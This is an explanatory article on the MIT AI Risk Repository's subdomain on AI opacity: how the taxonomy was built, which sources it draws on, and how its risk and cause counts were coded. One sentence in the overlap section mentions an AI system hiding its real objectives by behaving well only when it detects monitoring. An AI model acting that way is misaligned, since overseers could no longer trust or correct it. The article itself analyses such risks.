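# Lack of transparency or interpretability in the MIT AI Risk Repository (subdomain 7.4)

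## What does subdomain 7.4 cover, and how was it made?

The AI Risk Repository consists of a public database of risks from artificial intelligence (AI) and two schemes for classifying them. Peter Slattery, Alexander Saeri and eight colleagues built it, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's FutureTech group and the University of Queensland maintain it. One scheme, the Domain Taxonomy, sorts risks by kind of hazard or harm into 7 domains and 24 subdomains. Subdomain 7.4, "Lack of transparency or interpretability", covers risks that arise because people cannot work out how an AI system reaches its decisions, or cannot obtain information that would help them do so.

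Ordinary software consists of rules that one programmer wrote and another can read, but developers make most modern AI systems by training a model on large amounts of data. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until the outputs are good enough. Nobody chose those numbers individually, so nobody can give the reason for each. Interpretability is how well people can still understand why a system produces a given output. Transparency is how much information about a system's data, design, testing and use is available to people outside it. "Opacity" can mean a lack of either or both.

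### The purpose of the repository

Researchers, companies and governments have published dozens of lists of AI risks, and the lists do not share a vocabulary. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, point out that "privacy" in one list concerns a model that leaks sensitive training data, and in another concerns freedom from government surveillance. They also give "Goodhart's law", "specification gaming", "reward hacking" and "mesa-optimization" as four names for a single phenomenon, in which a system optimises a measured stand-in for what people want. "Mesa-optimization" is a doubtful example, since AI safety researchers mostly use it for a trained model that has itself become an optimiser, possibly with a different goal from the one in training. Anyone who builds a shared classification has to judge many times over whether two phrases mean the same thing.

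To fix this, the team gathered the existing lists in one place. The database held a little over 700 risks when MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, announced the first version in 2024. The March 2026 paper describes the fourth version, which has 1,725 risk entries from 74 source documents. That version came out in December 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). Each risk entry is one category or subcategory of risk, which the team copied from a source document along with its description and page number. Coding an entry means assigning it to a category. The coders followed the source's wording and tried not to guess what its authors had meant.

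### How opacity got its number

The team did not design the categories from nothing. They used "best-fit framework synthesis", a method that Carroll, Booth and colleagues set out in 2011 in a review of people's views on taking drugs to prevent disease. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a published framework that already covers much of the ground.
2. Code a sample of the material against it.
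3. Look for common themes in whatever does not fit, and add, rename or restructure categories to make room.
4. Code more material against the new version, and repeat until everything relevant has a place.

This is faster than building a classification out of hundreds of separate items. But Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the starting framework influences the result, because later categories are shaped by what it left out.

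The Domain Taxonomy started from *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. (A second scheme, the Causal Taxonomy, covers who or what causes a risk, and when.) The Weidinger framework was among the most cited in the collection, and Weidinger and her colleagues had revised it over several publications. It has twenty subcategories in six areas: discrimination, hate speech and exclusion; information hazards, chiefly breaches of privacy; misinformation; malicious uses; harms from human-computer interaction; and environmental and socioeconomic harms.

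Weidinger and colleagues do not include opacity among the twenty. The omission makes sense because they were mostly listing harms, such as repeating a stereotype, leaking a secret or making a job worse. An unexplained output makes other failures harder to notice, prove or repair, but it harms nobody merely by being unexplained, so it has no obvious place in such a list.

Saeri did the coding in three rounds. In the first, he took 100 entries, compared each description with the text of the Weidinger categories, and discussed the results with Slattery. The entries that most often did not fit concerned safety failures, technical limitations and security weaknesses. The two therefore added a seventh area, "AI system capability & safety", where "Lack of transparency/interpretability" first appeared as 7.3. At that stage, 7.4 was "AI sentience and rights" and 7.5 was lethal autonomous weapons.

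In the second round, Saeri coded another 100 entries and rechecked the first batch. Most of the resulting changes broadened labels that had fit only language models. The seventh area was given its present name, "AI system safety, failures & limitations", and autonomous weapons were moved out of it; the final scheme covers them mainly under misuse. Opacity stayed at 7.3, but the slash in its name was replaced with "or", which fits the category because an entry can qualify by describing either a lack of transparency or a lack of interpretability.

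The third round covered the remaining 577 entries, and Saeri then presented the scheme to all the co-authors. Subcategory 7.1, on AI systems that pursue their own goals, turned out to cover both what a misaligned system does and what a system is able to do. The authors moved the second subject into a new subcategory, 7.2, called "AI possessing dangerous capabilities". The subcategories after it moved down one place, so opacity became 7.4. The new number doesn't reflect a change in content or a ranking by importance. A later version of the repository added multi-agent risks as 7.6, bringing the total from 23 subdomains to 24.

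The authors also wrote the short definitions in this third round, so Saeri had sorted all 777 entries of the original database before 7.4 had its present definition. For those entries, the definition summarizes what he had already grouped together. Coders had the finished wording from the start only in later updates.

### The short definition

The 2026 paper and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the repository's public web page, describe subdomain 7.4 in the same words. It covers "Challenges in understanding or explaining the decision-making processes of AI systems". These challenges can make people mistrust a system, make it harder to enforce rules or hold anyone responsible for harm, and prevent people from finding and correcting errors.

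These consequences affect different people. Users may mistrust and reject a system that gives good answers because they can't tell that the answers are good. Compliance and accountability concern regulators, courts and anyone seeking redress. Developers and operators have to correct errors, and may see that a system went wrong without knowing which part of it to change. Under the definition, opacity "can lead to" each of these consequences, but there is no estimate of how often it does. Slattery and colleagues also recorded no likelihood or severity for any entry in the database.

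This wording clearly covers interpretability, through the phrase "understanding or explaining", but not transparency. It doesn't mention documents that a company has not written or data that it will not release. A reader could include those cases by arguing that people who lack information have "challenges in understanding", but that takes a generous reading, and someone who sees only the web page has little reason to read it that way. This matters beyond the database because the MIT AI Risk Initiative also applies its risk categories to other collections, including a tracker of reported AI incidents and a map of laws and governance documents.

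### The longer description

The paper's supplement has a fuller account, which begins with causes. Jess Graham, one of the authors, wrote the account from the entries in the category, and the other authors reviewed it.

Graham's first cause is the complexity of the models. Many of them, especially those that use deep learning (training networks with many layers of simple computing units), involve mathematical structures that even experts find hard to interpret. The second cause is the training data. A system learns its patterns from so much material that people cannot easily trace how particular data points shaped its development or its decisions. This is a separate problem from the model's complexity, because someone might describe exactly what a model computes and still not know which training examples led to that computation.

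Third, companies often treat their algorithms, data and methods as proprietary and may be reluctant to share them, so people outside these companies lack information that someone inside them has.

Graham then turns to the effects, starting with those on users. People who cannot question how a system reached an output may lose confidence in it and resist adopting it. They may also misread its results or struggle to find and correct mistakes. On trust, she discusses only the problem of having too little. Trusting a system beyond its actual abilities belongs to a separate subdomain (5.1, "Overreliance and unsafe use"), although a user who cannot see how a system reached an answer is at risk of both.

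Regulation is harder when auditors have obscured or incomplete information, because they may be unable to check a system for bias, accuracy and fairness, or to reproduce it. If nobody can assess whether a system complies with the rules, there may be a "responsibility gap", a term Graham takes from Giarmoleo and colleagues (2024), in which it is hard or impossible to hold anyone accountable. She singles out medicine and the military as fields where this problem is pressing. A wrong diagnosis or treatment recommendation directly affects a patient, and a wrong military decision can kill many people.

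### A technical problem and a problem of disclosure

Complexity and large volumes of data make a system hard for anyone to interpret, including its developers, while secrecy makes it non-transparent to outsiders. Either condition can occur without the other. A laboratory could publish a model's code, internal numbers, training data and test results, and still nobody could explain a particular answer. Conversely, a lender could score applicants with a five-line formula that any clerk would understand, but keep it a trade secret.

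Both kinds of problem appear in the source documents. PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that republishes the MIT data, lists under 7.4 an entry on "the black box problem" from a 2024 report by the legal scholar Florence G'sell. G'sell writes that systems have become so complex that even the most advanced experts can no longer trace their decisions. People can observe the inputs and outputs, but even the developers cannot explain in detail why a given input produces a given output. Disclosure would not help, because the developers do not have this explanation to disclose.

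The AI Risk Atlas of the technology company IBM also has entries in 7.4, and they focus on documentation. IBM's *Lack of system transparency risk for AI* describes insufficient documentation of the system that uses a model, and of the model's purpose within it. A competent team could fix this by writing the missing documents. IBM's *Lack of model transparency risk for AI* attributes the risk both to poor documentation of how developers designed, built and evaluated a model and to "the absence of insights into the inner workings of the model". The repository's coders grouped these entries with G'sell's entry on the black box, although IBM classes the model transparency risk as non-technical, under governance, and G'sell's entry comes under "Technical and operational risks".

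There is a case for grouping secrecy with lack of interpretability. Outside researchers usually need access to a model to study its inner workings, so secrecy holds back interpretability. The two also look much alike to an auditor or a rejected loan applicant, who asks for an explanation and gets no usable answer in either case.

Lack of transparency and lack of interpretability, however, need very different remedies. A legislature can order a company to hand over its test results, but it cannot make a neural network understandable by law. Some of the effects in Graham's description also depend much more on one condition than on the other. An auditor with enough access can measure whether a system makes more mistakes for one group of people than for another without understanding how it works internally, so the auditor needs transparency. Someone who wants to know why the system turned down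 a particular applicant needs interpretability, which a full set of documents may not provide. A count of entries in 7.4 does not distinguish between these two needs.

### The neighbours in domain 7

Domain 7 grew out of material that did not fit the Weidinger framework, and its six subdomains are correspondingly mixed.

| Subdomain | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | Systems that act against the aims of their designers or users, or against ethical standards |
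| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as deception, cyber-offence or weapons development |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | Systems that perform unreliably or fail when conditions change |
| 7.4 Lack of transparency or interpretability | Difficulty in understanding or explaining how systems reach decisions |
| 7.5 AI welfare and rights | The treatment of AI systems that might be sentient |
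| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | Conflict, collusion and cascading failures among interacting systems |

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's one-line summary of the domain on its public page mentions unsafe operation, misaligned goals, poor robustness and dangerous capabilities, but not opacity. Subdomain 7.4 is an odd member of the group anyway, because it concerns what people can find out about a system, while 7.1 to 7.3 concern what a system does or can do.

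Subdomain 7.4 overlaps with other subdomains. A system might hide its real objectives by behaving well only when it detects monitoring. People would then be seriously ignorant of how it works, but the paper covers this kind of concealment under 7.1 and 7.2. Company secrecy also overlaps with subdomain 6.5, "Governance failure". Its long description includes the points that technology companies know far more about their systems than regulators do, and that opaque decisions make it hard to say who is responsible for the results. Coders put each entry in the single subdomain that seemed most relevant, so an entry about a regulator who cannot get information from a company could be in 6.5, and some of the source documents' material on transparency may be outside 7.4.

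## Which documents does 7.4 draw on, and how often does the risk appear?

Of the repository's 74 source documents, 22 have at least one risk entry in subdomain 7.4. The oldest is a conference paper from 2016 and the newest are from 2025. The 22 also include literature surveys, government reports and a company website. The usefulness of this count depends on how Slattery and colleagues selected the 74 documents.

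### How the team found the documents

The team ran its main search on 4 April 2024 in Scopus, a large index of academic publications, and on seven preprint servers, which host papers not yet published in journals. A paper's title, abstract or keywords had to include a term for AI, one of "framework", "taxonomy" or "review", and one of "risk", "harm" or "hazard". None of these terms concerns transparency or explanation, so the search did not favour documents about opacity. It would miss an interpretability paper that did not use "risk", "harm" or "hazard" in those fields, but the team was looking for broad lists of risks.

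Two of the authors screened the titles and abstracts using ASReview, a program that learns from reviewers' decisions and ranks the records most likely to be relevant first. They planned to continue until several conditions held, including that the last 50 records were all irrelevant and that four papers they already knew to be important had appeared. The fourth paper did not appear because the program had ranked it several thousand places further down, which they attributed to a bug. After they switched to a different learning model, both found the paper within their first two records. They noticed the failure only because they knew which paper to expect, so they could have missed a relevant document they didn't already know about.

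The other two routes help make up for such misses. The team went through the bibliographies of the documents it had, and through later papers that cited them. It also asked the documents' authors and other experts what was missing, and it now takes suggestions from anyone through a form on the website. All 31 documents added since the first version came from suggestions. The team received 44 suggestions and accepted 22 between May 2024 and March 2025, then received 78 and accepted nine by December 2025.

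Of the 74 documents, 40 came from suggestions, 21 from the database search and 13 from the citation search. Ten of the suggested documents have an entry in 7.4, as do six from the database search and six from the citation search. The citation search has the highest share (six of 13), but with numbers this small that could easily be chance.

Five authors copied out the risks individually and met to settle doubtful cases. Each entry uses the source's own words, but the person who copied it chose where to begin and end, and sometimes left out sentences in between.

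### The 22 documents

The years and types below follow the repository's own list, except for the papers by Schnitzer, Gipiškis and Uuk. The list calls these journal articles, but they appear here as preprints, as they do in the repository's bibliography. The last column shows how many 7.4 entries each document had in May 2026 in PromptRiskDB, the third-party copy of the database.

| Document | Year | Type | Entries |
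|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, *AI Risk Atlas* | 2025 | Website | 6 |
| Saghiri and colleagues, *A Survey of Artificial Intelligence Challenges* | 2022 | Journal article | 4 |
| Schnitzer and colleagues, *AI Hazard Management* | 2024 | Preprint | 4 |
| Teixeira and colleagues, *An Exploratory Diagnosis of Artificial Intelligence Risks for a Responsible Governance* | 2022 | Conference paper | 3 |
| Gipiškis and colleagues, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* | 2024 | Preprint | 3 |
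| Liu and colleagues, *Trustworthy LLMs* | 2024 | Preprint | 2 |
| Kumar and Singh, *Ethical Issues in the Development of Artificial Intelligence* | 2023 | Journal article | 2 |
| Nah and colleagues, *Generative AI and ChatGPT* | 2023 | Journal article | 2 |
| Uuk and colleagues, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* | 2025 | Preprint | 2 |
| Meek and colleagues, *Managing the Ethical and Risk Implications of Rapid Advances in Artificial Intelligence* | 2016 | Conference paper | 1 |
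| Everitt, Lea and Hutter, *AGI Safety Literature Review* | 2018 | Preprint | 1 |
| Hogenhout, *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations* | 2021 | Preprint | 1 |
| Steimers and Schneider, *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* | 2022 | Journal article | 1 |
| Paes and colleagues, *Social Impacts of Artificial Intelligence and Mitigation Recommendations* | 2023 | Conference paper | 1 |
| Sherman and Eisenberg, *AI Risk Profiles* | 2023 | Journal article | 1 |
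| UK Government Office for Science, *Future Risks of Frontier AI* | 2023 | Report | 1 |
| Giarmoleo and colleagues, *What Ethics Can Say on Artificial Intelligence* | 2024 | Journal article | 1 |
| G'sell, *Regulating under Uncertainty* | 2024 | Report | 1 |
| Hagendorff, *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI* | 2024 | Preprint | 1 |
| US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* | 2024 | Report | 1 |
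| China's National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), *AI Safety Governance Framework* | 2024 | Report | 1 |
| Perlo and colleagues, *Embodied AI* | 2025 | Preprint | 1 |

The column adds up to 41. The MIT AI Risk Initiative asks AI assistants to check its own pages before giving exact counts and to prefer those pages to third-party copies, but its public database page gives no total for 7.4. The total of 41 agrees with what the team has published. PromptRiskDB's entries come from exactly the 22 documents that Slattery and colleagues mark under 7.4. Forty-one is also 2.7% of the 1,506 entries that the team coded by domain, which rounds to the 3% given in the paper. The percentages in the paper's breakdown of 7.4 by cause all correspond to whole numbers of entries out of 41.

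### What their authors write about opacity

Several authors attribute the problem to the complexity of the models. Saghiri and colleagues, in an entry that PromptRiskDB reproduces, write that AI systems are known as black boxes because their "non-linear and complex structure" hides how they arrive at a prediction. Under the heading "Verifiability", they worry that nobody can check a system's code before a hospital or an army relies on it. The reports by TC260 and G'sell also describe AI systems as black boxes.

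Steimers and Schneider, writing from a German occupational safety institute, treat transparency and explainability as matters of degree. In their entry, also in PromptRiskDB, transparency depends on information about the model behind a decision, while explainability concerns expressing the influences on a result in a form that humans understand. They warn that a system with little transparency can pose risks to fairness, security and accountability.

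IBM focuses on records of how AI is built and used, and it gives legal, ethical and practical reasons why model transparency matters. Without information about how a model was made, it is harder to evaluate the model's risks, change it or reuse it. Knowing who built a model can also help someone decide whether to trust it. For system transparency, the difficulty is seeing what the model's outputs contribute to the application around it. IBM's *Lack of AI agent transparency risk for AI* covers the same problem in AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and includes how an agent interacts with other agents, tools and resources. These gaps often affect engineers at companies that have built products on another company's model. Subdomain 7.4's description has little about these engineers because it concentrates on users and regulators.

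Loss of trust is the effect with the widest support. Kumar and Singh, quoted by PromptRiskDB, write that people who do not understand a system may become suspicious of it and reluctant to adopt it, and that the system becomes harder to hold accountable. In their PromptRiskDB entry, Nah and colleagues write that users who cannot interpret or evaluate generative AI's output may have trouble trusting it, and that a regulator would find it hard to judge whether the system is biased. These arguments are plausible, but neither passage includes data on how many users lost trust or how many regulators could not reach a judgement.

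Perlo and colleagues consider embodied AI, which acts in the physical world through robots and vehicles. Their example, in PromptRiskDB's *Lack of transparency, explainability, and trust*, is a self-driving car that suddenly changes lanes. They want "transparency of planned actions" as well as an explanation of the decision. An investigator needs the explanation afterwards, but other drivers need to know in advance what the car will do, and even perfect documentation of the kind IBM asks for would not tell them that.

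Jess Graham's long description of 7.4 in the repository covers only part of this material. She cites 11 documents, all from the repository's first version, including six for the claim about users' trust and only one, by Sherman and Eisenberg, for the claim that companies may be reluctant to share proprietary methods. She cites none of the ten documents added to 7.4 later, which supply 21 of the 41 entries and include IBM's atlas and the papers by Schnitzer, Gipiškis and Perlo. The description therefore omits IBM's concern for documentation and the moving car in Perlo's paper.

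### How often the risk appears

Slattery and colleagues report that 7.4 accounts for 3% of entries and appears in 30% of documents. The table compares 7.4 with the rest of domain 7 in both the first version of the repository (43 documents and 777 entries) and the version that the March 2026 paper describes.

| Subdomain | Share of documents, 2024 | Share of documents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | 46% | 49% |
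| 7.2 Dangerous capabilities | 20% | 26% |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 59% | 56% |
| 7.4 Lack of transparency or interpretability | 27% | 30% |
| 7.5 AI welfare and rights | 2% | 3% |
| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | not yet a category | 7% |

Opacity appears in far fewer documents than unreliable performance or misaligned goals, but in far more than AI welfare or multi-agent risks. Subdomain 7.4 is slightly below average in both its share of documents and its share of entries. A document covers eight of the 24 subdomains on average, so the average subdomain appears in about a third of documents. The average subdomain has about 4% of the entries.

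The rise from 27% to 30% is probably not a trend. The earlier figure works out at 11 of the 41 documents that had any coded risks, but the 2024 paper's table marks 12 documents under 7.4. The missing one may be Hagendorff's review, whose entry still has no causal codes in PromptRiskDB's copy. With all 12 included, the share was 28% of the 43 documents. It has changed little since, because ten of the 31 documents added later are in 7.4. Of the nine documents in the latest batch, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative added in December 2025, only the one by Perlo and colleagues has an entry there.

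Opacity also tends to appear in documents that list many risks. The 22 documents that include it cover an average of 11 subdomains each, compared with eight for the whole collection. The broadest, by Gipiškis and colleagues, covers 20. The pattern is partly automatic, because a longer list is more likely to include any given risk. Kumar and Singh, by contrast, cover only four subdomains, including 7.4, so they saw opacity as one of the main ethical problems of AI.

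### What the counts can bear

The number of documents is a better measure than the number of entries, which depends heavily on how finely an author divides the subject. Five documents (by IBM, Saghiri, Schnitzer, Teixeira and Gipiškis) supply 20 of the 41 entries, while 13 of the 22 supply one each. IBM's atlas treats models, systems and agents as separate cases, with descriptions that differ by a few words. G'sell puts the black box problem under one heading and gets one entry, regardless of how much she writes about it. If IBM had also used a single heading, 7.4 would have 36 entries instead of 41, with the same level of concern about opacity.

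The share of documents, 30%, is the better figure to quote because it avoids this problem by counting each document once. Its weakness is that a passing remark with its own heading counts as much as a chapter.

The 22 documents provide fewer than 22 independent findings that opacity is a risk. At least six are identified in their full titles as reviews of earlier work (those by Saghiri, Liu, Everitt, Giarmoleo, Hagendorff and Meek), and a review can include opacity because earlier authors did. Ordinary articles also borrow arguments. Nah and colleagues take the point about trust from a 2016 paper by Burrell and the point about regulators from a 2017 paper by Rieder and Simon. If another document in the collection relied on the same two papers, the repository would count the same argument twice. Risto Uuk and Peter Slattery co-wrote both the repository and the work by Uuk and colleagues. That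 gives no reason to doubt the two entries from Uuk and colleagues, but their agreement with the repository that opacity belongs on the list is weak confirmation.

The documents without an entry also overlap. Three are by Weidinger and colleagues, who published versions of their framework in 2021, 2022 and 2023. Two are successive editions of the international scientific report on AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Counting each group as one document would reduce the number that omit opacity, just as tracing the reviews back to their sources would reduce the number that include it. The 30% figure is a fair description of this collection, but it isn't a statistical estimate of how many experts regard opacity as a risk.

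### Prominent documents with no entry

Some of the best-known documents in the repository have no entries in 7.4. One is the 2022 framework by Weidinger and colleagues, which was the starting point for the Domain Taxonomy. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a research agenda by Anwar and colleagues, has entries that coders placed in 11 other subdomains. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also has entries in 11 other subdomains, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Gabriel and colleagues, has entries in 16.

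Google DeepMind is the most common affiliation in the collection, with six documents, but none of them is in 7.4. The six are the three Weidinger papers, the paper by Gabriel and colleagues, a paper on testing models for extreme risks and a study of how people misuse generative AI. Given those subjects, their absence probably reflects the kind of list the authors were making more than a view about opacity.

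A document can discuss opacity and still have no entry in 7.4, because a missing entry shows only that coders assigned none of the categories copied from that document to the subdomain. *The Dark Sides of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Wirtz and colleagues, has no entry there. Yet Slattery and colleagues cite it in the repository's description of subdomain 6.5, "Governance failure", for the point that complexity makes it very difficult to understand how an AI system reached a decision, and therefore who is responsible for the consequences. That is almost the definition of 7.4, but coders could put an entry in only one subdomain. Adding this document would raise the share only from 30% to 31%, but others may be in the same position, so 30% is a minimum for the share of documents that discuss opacity at all.

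## What causes does the repository assign to the risk?

The repository's second scheme, the Causal Taxonomy, classifies each risk by who or what causes it, whether they do so intentionally, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Considered separately, the most common categories for subdomain 7.4 are "AI system", "unintentional" and "after deployment". Coders marked none of the subdomain's entries as intentional.

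Slattery and colleagues made a separate scheme for causes because the source documents used two kinds of categories, and neither could cover the other's material. Some documents explained how, when or why a risk might arise, in categories too broad to identify particular harms, while others listed particular harms without exploring what led to them.

### The origin of the Causal Taxonomy

The starting framework was *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016) by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It defines eight pathways by combining two times, before and after deployment, with four causes. People may make a system dangerous on purpose or by mistake, its environment may make it dangerous, or it may become dangerous by itself, for instance by improving its own abilities. Using a language model to write fake news for political gain falls under "on purpose, after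 deployment".

Yampolskiy's paper, which is about systems that become dangerous, has no entry in 7.4, and neither does the Weidinger framework. Both of the repository's taxonomies therefore started from lists that did not include opacity.

The team's first draft split Yampolskiy's "cause" into two variables: whether the cause lay inside or outside the AI system, and whether anyone intended the result. One level of intent was "environmental", for risks that arise without an intentional actor. Its example, "Because of complexity, AI might have unexpected negative effects", comes close to describing a black box.

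Coders later moved that level out of intent because they had only used it to record that nobody had acted. They also replaced "cause" with "actor", because "cause" seemed to cover intent, timing and much else. In the next round they reduced every variable to two main levels and an "other". An outside reviewer then objected that "actor" confused AI agents with AI tools, since people use guns to kill but guns are not actors. The team then renamed the variable "entity".

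| Variable | First level | Second level | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human: a decision or action by people | AI: a decision or action by an AI system | Human-AI interaction, or an unclear cause |
| Intent | Intentional: an expected outcome of pursuing a goal | Unintentional: an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal | Not clearly specified |
| Timing | Before deployment | After training and deployment | Both, or not specified |

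Yampolskiy did not define deployment. The team took it to begin when end users have the product, and not only its developers.

Coders followed the source's wording, as they did for the Domain Taxonomy, and chose "other" if an entry fitted two levels of a variable. "Other" therefore includes entries that plainly cover both phases of a system's life as well as entries that mention neither. The first draft had separate levels for "both" and "unclear". The definition of "other" for entity varies. Slattery and colleagues include risks from the interaction of people and AI, while the MIT AI Risk Initiative defines it on its public page only as "some other reason or ambiguous".

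### The figures for 7.4

The table sets the percentages for 7.4 beside those for the whole database, where coders could assign causes to 1,480 entries.

| Variable and level | 7.4 | Entries in 7.4 (reconstructed) | Whole database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity: AI | 51% | 21 | 42% |
| Entity: human | 20% | 8 | 38% |
| Entity: other | 29% | 12 | 20% |
| Intent: intentional | none | 0 | 35% |
| Intent: unintentional | 56% | 23 | 35% |
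| Intent: other | 44% | 18 | 30% |
| Timing: before deployment | 15% | 6 | 13% |
| Timing: after deployment | 51% | 21 | 62% |
| Timing: other | 34% | 14 | 25% |

Slattery and colleagues publish only percentages, so the numbers of entries are reconstructed from them. The subdomain's 3% share could mean anywhere from 38 to 52 entries. In that range, 41 is the only total that fits every percentage in the table with whole numbers of entries. A total of 45, for example, fits the figures for entity and intent, but no whole number of entries out of 45 gives 15% before deployment.

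PromptRiskDB also has 41 entries, but it has no codes for Hagendorff's. They were probably left out of the copy, because the published percentages can only be right if all 41 entries have codes.

The published figures for entity and intent combined give the same total, and they can be turned into entries in the same way.

| | Unintentional | Intent unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 16 | 5 | 21 |
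| Human | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Other | 4 | 8 | 12 |

The largest group, with 39% of the entries, is classified as caused by AI and unintentional, about twice that combination's share of the whole database. The subdomain differs most from the database in intent. None of its 41 entries is classified as intentional, while about 14 would be if it matched the database average. The only other subdomain with no intentional entries is 7.5, on AI welfare and rights, and its percentages suggest that it has just three entries.

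Timing differs less. Only six of the 41 entries (15%) place the risk before deployment, even though developers choose a model's structure and train it before anyone else uses it. Many of the concerns, such as a user's mistrust or a mistake that nobody can trace, arise once the system is in use. Moving one entry changes a percentage by more than two points, so the gap between 15% and 13% is too small to be meaningful.

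### Two black boxes with different codes

The entity figures depend on fine judgements about wording, as two of the repository's entries on black boxes show. The codes and text for both are in PromptRiskDB, which imported its records from MIT's spreadsheet.

One entry comes from the AI safety framework of TC260, the Chinese standards committee. PromptRiskDB lists it as *Risks from models and algorithms (Risks of explainability)*. It concerns deep learning algorithms with complex internal workings, whose "black-box or grey-box inference process results in unpredictable and untraceable outputs". If something goes wrong, people struggle to correct the output quickly or to trace its origin and hold someone accountable. The repository codes the responsible entity as AI, the intent as unintentional and the timing as "other".

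The second is G'sell's entry, in PromptRiskDB's *Opacity (the black box problem)*, on models that even their developers cannot explain. It has the same intent and timing codes as the TC260 entry, but its entity is coded as "other".

A strict reading could justify the difference. In TC260's sentence, the algorithm's inference process produces the bad result, so the AI system is the cause. G'sell describes a relation between a model and the people who fail to understand it, which fits the "other" level if that includes human-AI interaction. Still, both passages describe the same technical fact, and someone who filtered the database for risks caused by AI would find only TC260's entry.

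Both documents were added to the repository after its first version. For such additions, one author copies out the risks and codes them, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's (2025) notes on its December 2024 update. No second person codes the entries independently, so a mismatch like this one can easily go unnoticed.

Other entries divide in the same way. PromptRiskDB lists the entity as "other" for the passage by Nah and colleagues about generative models whose reasoning users cannot see. It lists the passage by Saghiri and colleagues about black boxes in hospitals and armies as AI, unintentional and after deployment, although they also attribute the problem to the complexity of the systems.

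Small changes in the coders' judgement would therefore change AI's share of the entries. If they had treated the entries by G'sell and Nah as they treated TC260's, they would have coded 23 of the 41 entries (56%) as AI. If they had instead treated the entries by TC260 and Saghiri as they treated G'sell's, the count would drop to 19 (46%), and AI would lose its majority. AI would still be the most common level in either case.

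### Opacity as a "decision or action"

An entry belongs under AI if the risk is due to "a decision or action made by an AI system". Slattery and colleagues give the examples of generating harmful content and disempowering humans, both of which a system might do. A neural network's opacity is neither a decision nor an action, since the network is just as opaque when nobody is running it.

Coders nevertheless used this level for entries that describe a property. One is PromptRiskDB's *Transparency and explainability*, which contains Kumar and Singh's passage. The interviewees complain that they do not know how AI systems reach judgements, and the explanation given is that such systems are "typically opaque". Coders classified the entry as AI, unintentional and after deployment, although the only thing a system does in the passage is make the judgements that people want explained.

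The code AI makes some sense if the relevant action is the unexplained decision. When a system rejects a loan application, the system has acted, and the applicant suffers because no one can give the reason. This reading works less well for the German entry by Steimers and Schneider, in PromptRiskDB's *Degree of Transparency and Explainability*, which has the same code. They define transparency as the degree to which "appropriate information about the system is communicated to relevant stakeholders", and it is mostly people who communicate that information.

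The first draft of the taxonomy would have handled this better, because its "internal" level covered risks "due to the AI system itself" and didn't mention a decision or action. A black box fits that description. The change from "actor" to "entity" partly restored that idea, but the definition kept the language of acting. The 51% is therefore best read as the share of entries in which authors attribute the problem to the system. It does not measure how much of the problem is outside human control, because developers choose which kind of model to build and how much to record about it.

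This affects how regulators could use the repository. Slattery and colleagues suggest that they could address risks from human decisions through training requirements and risks from AI actions through technical standards. For the Steimers and Schneider entry, regulators would then set a technical standard for the system, although part of the remedy is to require its provider to supply information.

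### Why no entry is intentional

Jess Graham's long description of 7.4 mentions companies that treat their algorithms and data as proprietary. Withholding information to protect a trade secret seems a clear case of an intentional cause. The taxonomy counts any expected outcome of pursuing a goal as intentional, and a company that keeps its methods from rivals expects outsiders not to know them.

The definition of intentional risk might also cover opacity that is expected but not wanted. Suppose a bank chooses a neural network over a simple formula because the network predicts defaults better, knowing that its staff will be unable to explain why loans are refused. Slattery and colleagues elsewhere describe unintentional risks as "unintended consequences", which suggests that this opacity is unintentional, so a coder could defend either answer.

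Coders used the intentional level at least once for 19 of the 22 documents with entries in 7.4, always for an entry in another subdomain. Its absence from 7.4 must therefore be due mainly to how these documents describe opacity, rather than to coders avoiding the level in general.

Deliberate secrecy is most likely to appear in the entries about disclosure. IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) attributes the risk to insufficient documentation, which may occur because a team was busy, nobody asked for it, or a lawyer advised against it. The entry doesn't give a reason, so a coder who follows the wording cannot supply one.

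Coders placed a related IBM entry, PromptRiskDB's *Lack of training data transparency*, under 6.5 ("Governance failure") rather than 7.4. The entry concerns missing records of how developers collected, curated and used a model's data. Coders classified its cause as human, unintentional and before deployment. Those codes fit a team that neglects its records, though the entry's text does not rule out a team that deliberately keeps none.

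IBM's entries are weak evidence on intent, however, because coders marked nothing in IBM's atlas as intentional, even under disinformation and surveillance (4.1) and fraud and scams (4.3), where more than four in five entries in the database are marked intentional. Whoever coded the atlas was either unusually strict about inferring a purpose or left something out. The document by Schnitzer and colleagues is more informative because some of its entries in other subdomains are marked intentional, but none of its four entries in 7.4 are.

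Only 3% of the entries in the neighbouring category, "Governance failure", are intentional, which works out at two, so deliberate secrecy has not simply been classified there instead.

Some intentional opacity may be hidden in the "other" level of intent, which holds 18 of the 41 entries in 7.4. If a passage blames opacity partly on the complexity of models and partly on trade secrets, it describes both an accident and a choice, so coders classify it as "other". The eight entries with a human cause fit this explanation. Coders judged three of them unintentional and could not settle the intent of the remaining five. By contrast, they judged 16 entries with an AI cause unintentional and five unclear.

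## What do critics say, and do the criticisms hold for 7.4?

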